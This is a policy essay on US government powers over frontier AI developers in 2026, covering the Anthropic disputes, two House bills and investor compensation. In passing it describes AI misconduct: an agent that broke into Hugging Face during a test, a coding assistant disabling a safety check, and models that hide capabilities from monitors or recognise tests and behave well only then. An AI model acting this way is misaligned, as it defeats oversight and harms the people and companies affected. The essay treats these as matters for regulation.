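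The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Lin rejected the much wider ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, though Huamani expected the government to fight that ruling. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes any business to punishment if it refuses a Pentagon demand. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

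Lin and the government agree that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so losing a contract is an ordinary business risk. The ban on contractors went further, because it threatened sales that had nothing to do with the Pentagon. This is closer to hold-up because Anthropic had already built and trained its models and stood to lose other customers unless it accepted new terms.

The courts gave some protection, but slowly. Final judgment in California came almost six months after the designation, which is a large part of a model's useful life. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. A utility that challenges its regulated prices as confiscation can at least argue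 about money alone, without the court also having to consider the needs of a military at war.

### From a disclaimer to a ban in ten days

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework for the most advanced AI models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were covered. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or says when the general public would get the model. The order does state that nothing in its section on testing authorises compulsory licensing.

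On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it shut off both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

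The government had a serious security reason. Anthropic had reported that an early version of Mythos could find critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser by itself. Officials then learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that might let unapproved users exploit this ability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the government had first asked Anthropic to delay the release, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. The warning apparently came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from a false alarm, so the concern is more likely to have been genuine.

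Critics objected mainly to how the government imposed the ban. Transformer, an AI news site, accepts that governments may need to block dangerous models, but calls this ban arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the ban came before the new testing process could have started. It also raises the possibility that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic played a part, which the administration's allies deny. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that such abrupt withdrawals undermined the government's programme for exporting American AI.

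The motive is unclear from the evidence, because an honest official facing a dangerous flaw might have acted just as fast, and a vindictive one could have given the same reasons. Investors can learn more from the legal route, which shows that a promise from one part of a government gives limited protection if it does not bind the others. The executive order disclaimed one power, but the Commerce Department held another. Similarly, in 1997 the government respected BT's licence but took its shareholders' money through a tax.

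The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). By then OpenAI had changed its own plans and, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a full launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI may also have shared the security concern, or thought that good relations were worth a 12-day delay. The think tank, a frequent critic of the president, grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

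The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. A developer deciding whether to spend $1,000m on training therefore has no public rule to check the government's later behaviour against. In this respect it is worse off than a utility, which can read its licence. On 29 September the president and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including the three leaders, had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These are promises from companies to the government, but investors also need promises from the government to companies.

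Large developers may not mind this discretion. Just Security argues that they benefit from a system in which officials and a few companies choose the trusted partners, because newcomers would struggle to get in. If so, the greater danger is the capture that Levine, Rickman and Trillas described, and a company on good terms with the White House could profit from the same powers that hurt Anthropic.

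Investors have not clearly been deterred, but the boom is poor evidence that they trust the government to show restraint. Anthropic raised $30bn in February, at a valuation of $380bn, and in June both it and OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public. Most of the February money probably came before the dispute became a crisis, and demand for AI was growing so fast that investors could hope to profit quickly whatever the government did. Argentina's telephone companies attracted money for the same reason.

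### Calls for public ownership

All of these acts restricted models or contracts. The government did not take over a developer, replace its managers, direct its research or acquire its shares. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest, but using the Act would have forced Anthropic to supply a product and left its owners in place. The journalist Kevin Roose still wondered whether the Pentagon dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought nationalisation unlikely "on the current trajectory".

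Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, with the public owning half the stock of the big AI companies through a national wealth fund. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues for more than half. It reasons that the companies can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair if AI destroys as many livelihoods as their own executives predict. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax", but that Trump himself hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes.

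The effect on investment would depend on how much the state pays for its shares. Suppose investors put $1,000m into a developer that they expect to be worth $1,500m. If the state buys half the shares for $750m, the investors lose nothing. If it takes that half for free, they are left with $750m, less than they put in, and they would not have invested had they expected this. A state that announced its share in advance and paid half the costs would avoid this problem.

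Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if financial markets rejected them. Public laboratories would then develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity companies. Investors would already have lost their money, so the state would have little left to take from them. But as with Railtrack, the government could influence whether markets rejected a company. It can affect the value of a developer's shares by holding back a model for weeks or frightening away customers. The bodies running the data centres would also face the old temptation to keep charges too low to pay for new equipment.

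In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that it cannot be left to oligarchs. Because this argument rests on AI's danger, it applies to a profitable company as much as to a failing one. Unlike Schneier and Sanders's condition, it would therefore expose investors to a takeover just when their investment had succeeded.

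Adam Thierer had already made the opposing case in June, in response to Senator Sanders and to reports that officials were discussing public stakes with AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats full ownership and partial stakes as two forms of the same mistake. Thierer argues that officials who own part of an industry end up deciding which companies and technologies deserve support, which harms competition. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A broad tax can also take quasi-rents, but it would be harder to aim at one company the government disliked. Thierer's argument is a weaker answer to Ackerman, because competition does not by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

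## Institutions that could keep a takeover of AI developers from coming early

No American law sets out when the government may take control of a dangerous AI developer. If Congress passed one, it would create a conditional takeover regime like the one for British water companies. The government might then take control before the law's conditions were met, perhaps because officials wanted the technology or disliked its owners. This would cost investors money, and the fear of it would discourage investment. The government might also fail to act after the conditions were met, as Thames Water's critics accuse ministers of doing. That failure would endanger everyone the AI system could harm.

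Safeguards against a premature takeover usually make it more likely that a necessary one is delayed or blocked. If three agencies had to approve a takeover, officials would find it harder to act too soon, but any one of the agencies could block a takeover that was urgently needed.

### What the fear of an early takeover costs

Let h be the chance in any year that the government takes over a developer too early, and k the fraction of the company's value that investors then receive. They lose the rest, 1 − k, so they demand a higher return to make up for the risk:

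extra return ≈ h(1 − k)

If h is 5% and k is 0.4, the extra return is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percentage points. Investors who would otherwise have accepted 8% now want about 11%, which on $10bn of capital comes to another $300m a year. Changing h and k gives:

| Chance of early takeover each year | Share of value investors receive | Extra return they demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 40% | 0.6 points |
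| 5% | 90% | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1 points |

In this example, promising to pay investors 90% of the company's value reassures them slightly more than cutting the yearly chance of an early takeover to 1%, provided they believe the government will pay.

The formula probably understates the cost. A government has the most to gain from seizing a developer that is about to build a decisive system, so investors might lose the company in the year it became most valuable.

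Fear of a takeover is a poor way to slow AI development, even though some people would welcome anything that made it more expensive. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted development paused. When utility investors distrusted their government, they looked for quick returns and skimped on maintenance. An AI developer that feared a takeover might similarly release its models sooner, spend less on safety research that takes longer to produce results, and hide how capable its systems had become.

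### How much evidence to demand

Officials will seldom be certain that a system is dangerous. Let C be the cost of an unnecessary intervention and D the harm from failing to make a necessary one. Intervening is worthwhile if the probability of real danger is above

C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose an unnecessary takeover would cost $20bn and failing to prevent a disaster would cost $180bn. The government should then take over if it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. If a 45-day suspension would prevent the same disaster and an unnecessary one would cost only $2bn, the threshold for suspending is only about 1%.

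A sensible law would therefore let officials suspend a system briefly on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for a lasting takeover. Even under an honest government, many of these suspensions would prove unnecessary. Investors could tolerate this if the suspensions ended quickly and somebody covered the losses from the unnecessary ones.

### Carrying over the restraints on utility regulators

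Levy and Spiller wrote about telephone companies, and no published work appears to apply their framework to a state takeover of AI developers, so applying it here is an inference from utilities. The comparison is imperfect because a utility and its regulator deal with each other for decades, whereas a government may take over a leading AI developer only once. The government would then have less reason to protect its reputation, so preventing an early takeover would depend more on formal restraints.

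Levy and Spiller describe limits on a regulator's discretion and limits on changing the regulatory system. For AI developers, the first suggests allowing a takeover only after a measurable trigger is met, as certified by a body that does not gain from the takeover. The second suggests a statute that is hard to amend and that stops officials from using other powers to take over a developer. To enforce both limits, a developer would need fast court review, orders that expire automatically, and compensation set in advance.

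As with utilities, one missing restraint can make the others useless. A precise trigger in an AI safety law would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the Commerce Department used export controls instead.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest American proposal to such a power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the government order a company to shut down an AI system, but not take control of the company. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wanted to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership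 in January.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100m and the company earned at least $500m from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, and could extend the power to more companies without another vote in Congress.

The trigger is a "covered incident". One kind, which is easy to measure, occurs when a system does something its developer or operator did not intend and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100m of economic damage. A government that waited for this would act only after the harm. The other kinds allow earlier action but are much vaguer. They include a system concealing a capability or intention from its monitors, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. A coding assistant that switched off a safety check to finish its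 task might qualify. If such things happen often, the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any large developer, so the trigger would not restrain the Secretary.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that preceded it. Lawyers could argue that the test was no longer a "controlled environment" once the agent reached another company's computers, but they would still have to explain how a bill that covers only systems companies offer to others applies to an unreleased model.

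The Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither has to agree, and all three serve the same president. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and a court could examine whether it is. The Secretary has to report the reasons to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the reasons to the company.

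A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. In April that court refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic while it considered the case.

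A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20m a day. One with revenue above $7.3bn a year takes in more than that each day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to shut down a profitable system. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order. Other violations, such as failing to report an incident within 15 days, could bring fines of up to $2m a day.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, provides no compensation, and does not stop officials from using other laws. Its main protection for investors is that a shutdown gives the government no model to use or sell, so officials would be less tempted to act early than with a takeover. They could still threaten a shutdown to win concessions on something else. A company would also have to preserve the weights of a model it shut down, so the government could still take the model later if it found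 a way to do so.

### The FRONTIER Act

A rival U.S. House bill from the same week, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), restrains the government much more. The bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

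The government could therefore act before anyone was hurt. It could also restrict models that a developer uses only internally, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not cover. But officials would have to predict a disaster, and predictions are harder to verify than deaths that have already occurred.

The secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. Within 30 days of that request, the secretary would have to supply the evidence and justify the order at the hearing. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not repeat it without materially different facts. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings.

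Even with these limits, a mistaken order could be costly. A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court before the final order, except on constitutional grounds. If a model has to earn back its $1,000m cost evenly over one year, the developer would lose about $123m from a 45-day suspension, and another 90 days would bring the total to about $370m. An order would also normally extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so it could delay the developer's next product.

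The two bills compare as follows:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | Catastrophe is an imminent risk |
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Court review | Available at once, with no deadline | After a final order, with a duty to hurry |
| Changes to coverage | Secretary redefines it every year | Officials may only raise the thresholds |
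| Other legal routes | Open | Closed if the reason is imminent catastrophic risk |
| Compensation | None | None |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20m a day | Up to $10m a day, and prison for wilful violations |

The threshold rule is a useful commitment because officials could release companies from the law but not bring smaller ones into it. The most important protection, however, is the clause that would make the bill the only legal route for any official, "including the President", to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once if an official tried to use another law.

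This clause might have stopped the June export ban on Anthropic's models, but only if officials had called the danger imminent and catastrophic rather than an ordinary security concern. Judges would have to work out the officials' real reason, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon case. The clause would not have affected the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, which rested on different grounds.

The clause may be dropped. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no text has followed. The outline would let states keep stricter AI laws, whereas the July version would have stopped them from placing new duties on developers in several areas. More governments could then change the terms investors face.

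### Proposals from Anthropic and the Center for American Progress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that the government could block a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would stop models that reached certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could refuse even when no disaster was imminent.

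The timing of such a power may make it easier for investors to accept, even though it sounds more threatening than either bill. A developer told in advance that it may not train a model has not yet paid for the training. Blackman and Zeckhauser recommended the same order for power plants, with the regulator deciding before the company invests. The data centre is already a sunk cost, however, and could lose much of its value if the agency refused every large training run.

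Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure so that it avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. He has an obvious interest in this, because he heads Anthropic, which suffered from such decisions. The company could also benefit if smaller rivals found the rules harder to meet.

The speed limit would leave officials less discretion. A developer would have to wait before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A government would find it hard to apply such a rule unfairly because anyone can check how many days have passed. The developer could also keep selling the model during the wait.

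On 30 November, Anthropic announced its waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8% early that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors saw these safety limits as a loss comparable to expropriation. They may also have liked the limits better because the company chose them itself rather than having them imposed.

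On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capabilities but gave the government no role in enforcing them, as Parekh points out. Investors therefore need not fear that officials will misuse enforcement power. However, such limits do little about failure to act, because a company under commercial pressure can drop them.

The Center for American Progress, whose starting concern is presidential abuse, would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority officials used, and would also cover restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download. They would close the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves for officials who give a different reason for a restriction, but the think tank has not drafted the wording.

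A congressional override would probably be weak. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a bill and sending it to the president. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the measure and the emergency continued. It would be safer to make a takeover end after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it, because the president could not prolong it with a veto.

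### Who should certify the trigger

The certifying body should not gain from a takeover. This rules out the Pentagon, which wants the models, and rival developers, which want the customers. The Commerce Department also warrants caution because it imposed the June ban and would issue orders under the FRONTIER Act.

That bill would create a class of licensed private verifiers. A developer with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years would have to hire one, and the verifier would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

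Because the developer chooses the verifier, the verifier may be reluctant to offend its client. The government could counter this by revoking the verifier's licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe. But the verifier would do little to prevent an early takeover, since the secretary could issue an order without its agreement. The bill could fix this by requiring a verifier's certificate for any order to continue past its first 45 days. Verifiers would still need protection from the Commerce Department, which would license them and could threaten their business.

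A public body would be less dependent on developers. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, at least $84m a year. That is about a sixth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5, so CAISI would have to be selective about what it tested. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, and a fixed term might not do much to make its director independent of the president, since President Trump removed a federal trade commissioner whom the law protected from removal.

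A better arrangement might follow British special administration, in which the minister applies for an order and a judge makes it. American judges have secure jobs and gain nothing from owning a model. They lack technical knowledge, but they could appoint experts from several verifiers and ask each for a separate opinion. The judge should also ask whether the government itself helped cause the trigger, which went largely unexamined under the insolvency rules when Railtrack failed.

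To make inaction less likely, the law could let the certifying body apply to the judge without permission from a minister or secretary, which Britain's water regulator cannot do. A government embarrassed by the cost or politics of a takeover would then have to explain in court why it opposed one.

### Models that recognise tests and developers that hide results

A trigger based on tests is only as good as the tests. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The law could require either one failed test or two, and the table assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently:

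| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed test is enough | 90 | 10 | 198 |
| The model must fail two tests | 81 | 19 | 4 |
| One test, and dangerous models often recognise it | 30 | 70 | 198 |
| Two tests, and dangerous models often recognise them | 9 | 91 | 4 |

Requiring a second test almost eliminates wrongful takeovers and misses only nine more dangerous models. That seems worthwhile unless models learn to recognise tests and behave well during them. In the last two rows, each test catches only 30% of the dangerous models, and requiring a second test raises an already high miss rate. In practice, a model that recognises one test may recognise both, in which case the second test would raise the miss rate by less but also add little information about dangerous models.

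Certifiers therefore need evidence from ordinary use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. They could examine records of the model's past work or look inside it for signs of deception. The AI Kill Switch Act helps with this problem by relying on conduct outside tests, but it goes too far in excluding all conduct during them. If a model attacks a real company during a badly isolated test, the attack is very good evidence of what the model can do.

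Developers can also hide results. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that reports an incident risks a shutdown with no expiry date and no compensation. It may prefer to hide the incident and risk a fine of $2m a day, especially if nobody is likely to find out. The Secretary must consider voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a fine, but disclosure does not protect the developer from a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and lets members of the public report incidents too.

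Outside evaluators with access to a company's staff and systems would make concealment harder. The nonprofit evaluator METR has had such access at Anthropic since October. METR reported in November, according to The Straits Times, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A secretive developer might withhold such a finding. But a government could also learn from it which developer was most worth taking over, so the law should stop evaluators' confidential findings from reaching agencies that want to use the models.

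### Secret evidence and fast emergencies

The government's best evidence may come from spies or from a classified test. At the hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would receive all the information the secretary relied on, with no stated exception for secrets. An intelligence agency might then refuse to supply its evidence, and the secretary might fail to act on a real danger. If the law allowed secret evidence without safeguards, officials could justify an early takeover with claims that nobody outside the government could check.

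One compromise is to let lawyers and technical experts with security clearances examine the evidence on the developer's behalf. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have seen classified material this way. The arrangement works less well if the government can withdraw the clearances of people who argue against it, so a judge should control access. Where possible, officials should also have to reproduce the AI system's dangerous behaviour in front of the judge's experts, who could then assess it without knowing how the government first learned of it.

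Courts will sometimes be too slow, because an AI agent that is hacking hospitals may do most of its damage within hours. The order then has to come before the hearing, and the developer must already have a working way to stop the system. The AI Kill Switch Act rightly requires companies to maintain one. A developer could also use it voluntarily before any official had decided whether the trigger was met.

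The need for speed justifies acting without a judge for a few days, but not for 45. American federal courts can already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, and these normally expire within 14 days. Losing the $1,000m model for 14 days would cost its developer about $38m. If a judge had to confirm an order within 14 days, the government could still stop an attack at once, and a developer with a good case would lose much less.

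An emergency order should also go no further than the emergency requires. A shutdown is usually enough to stop a system from attacking someone. Taking control of the company makes sense only if a shutdown would fail, for example because the managers refused to obey, or would cause great harm, for example because hospitals depended on the system. In that case a court could appoint an independent administrator to make the system safe and then return the company to its owners. If the administrator could not hand the model to the armed forces or sell its services for the government's profit, officials would gain less from raising a false alarm.

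### Setting compensation in advance

The U.S. Constitution already requires the government to pay for property it takes. But a company that has to stop using a dangerous product usually gets no compensation, and a dispute over whether a takeover counts as a taking could last for years. A compensation formula in the statute would give investors a better idea of k, the fraction they would recover.

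The formula should not use the company's value on the day of the takeover, because the government could first drive the price down with threats. An average share price over the previous year would be harder to manipulate. Paying the full value of a leading developer would also be expensive, and a government might hesitate to take one over in a real emergency.

The payment could therefore depend on what a court later found. Suppose investors have put $20bn into a developer worth $50bn. If the trigger had not been met, investors would get either the full $50bn or the company back with damages. If the trigger had been met through no fault of the developer, they would get their $20bn back. If the managers had concealed the danger, investors would get only what remained after the company had paid for the harm. The government would then gain nothing financially from an early takeover, and investors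 would have a strong reason to insist on honest reporting.

As with concession contracts, the two sides would probably argue about who was at fault. The government would have billions of dollars at stake, so an independent court would have to decide. Congress should also set the money aside beforehand, since Argentina and Spain both left investors waiting years for what tribunals had awarded.

### Emergency powers

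A president might ignore the takeover law and claim emergency powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president this power.

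Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories to stop strikes and decided not to, which counted against Truman.

A clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act would put a president who used another route in the weakest legal position. But a conditional takeover law would also help a president who wanted to act early. Today a president who seized an AI developer would have to find authority in general laws such as the Defense Production Act, and might lose in court as Truman did. Under a takeover law, the president could claim Congress's explicit support, and the dispute would be over whether the trigger had been met. Judges often defer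 to the executive on such questions, as the Washington court did when it accepted the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic. A vague trigger could therefore leave investors worse off than no law.

*Youngstown* is encouraging on speed as well as principle, since the courts reached a final decision within 55 days of the seizure, while American troops were fighting. The steel mills were still there when the owners got them back. In the same time, an AI developer's researchers might leave and the government might copy its models. The court could order the government to delete the copies, but would struggle to check that it had.

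### What one Congress cannot promise for the next

Congress can repeal a takeover law or rewrite its trigger. The FRONTIER Act tries to make this harder by providing that no other law authorises a restriction of this kind unless it expressly mentions the bill's section on emergency orders. That rule would work well against officials who read an old statute too broadly, but it would not bind a later Congress. The Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that Congress can depart from such a rule without mentioning it, if its intention is clear enough.

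A law still has some protection in the United States, as Levy and Spiller's theory suggests, because repeal normally needs both chambers of Congress and the president. The protection is weakest after a frightening incident, when both parties may want to act and few legislators will care about investors.

A contract would be harder to escape. As in *Winstar*, the government could promise that if it used the takeover power outside the agreed conditions, or later changed those conditions, it would pay the developer a stated sum. In return, the developer could accept permanent evaluators and a duty to report dangers. Courts read such promises narrowly, so the contract would have to mention changes in the law explicitly. Congress would also have to authorise the contract, because American agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not approved.

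An agreement to pay compensation for an early takeover would protect investors better than the public. If the government agreed to pay $1,000m for taking over early, and expected the developer's next system to be worth $20,000m to it, it could pay in full and still expect to gain $19,000m. Investors who trusted the government to pay would continue to fund the company. The public would have to rely on the courts and Congress to stop the takeover.
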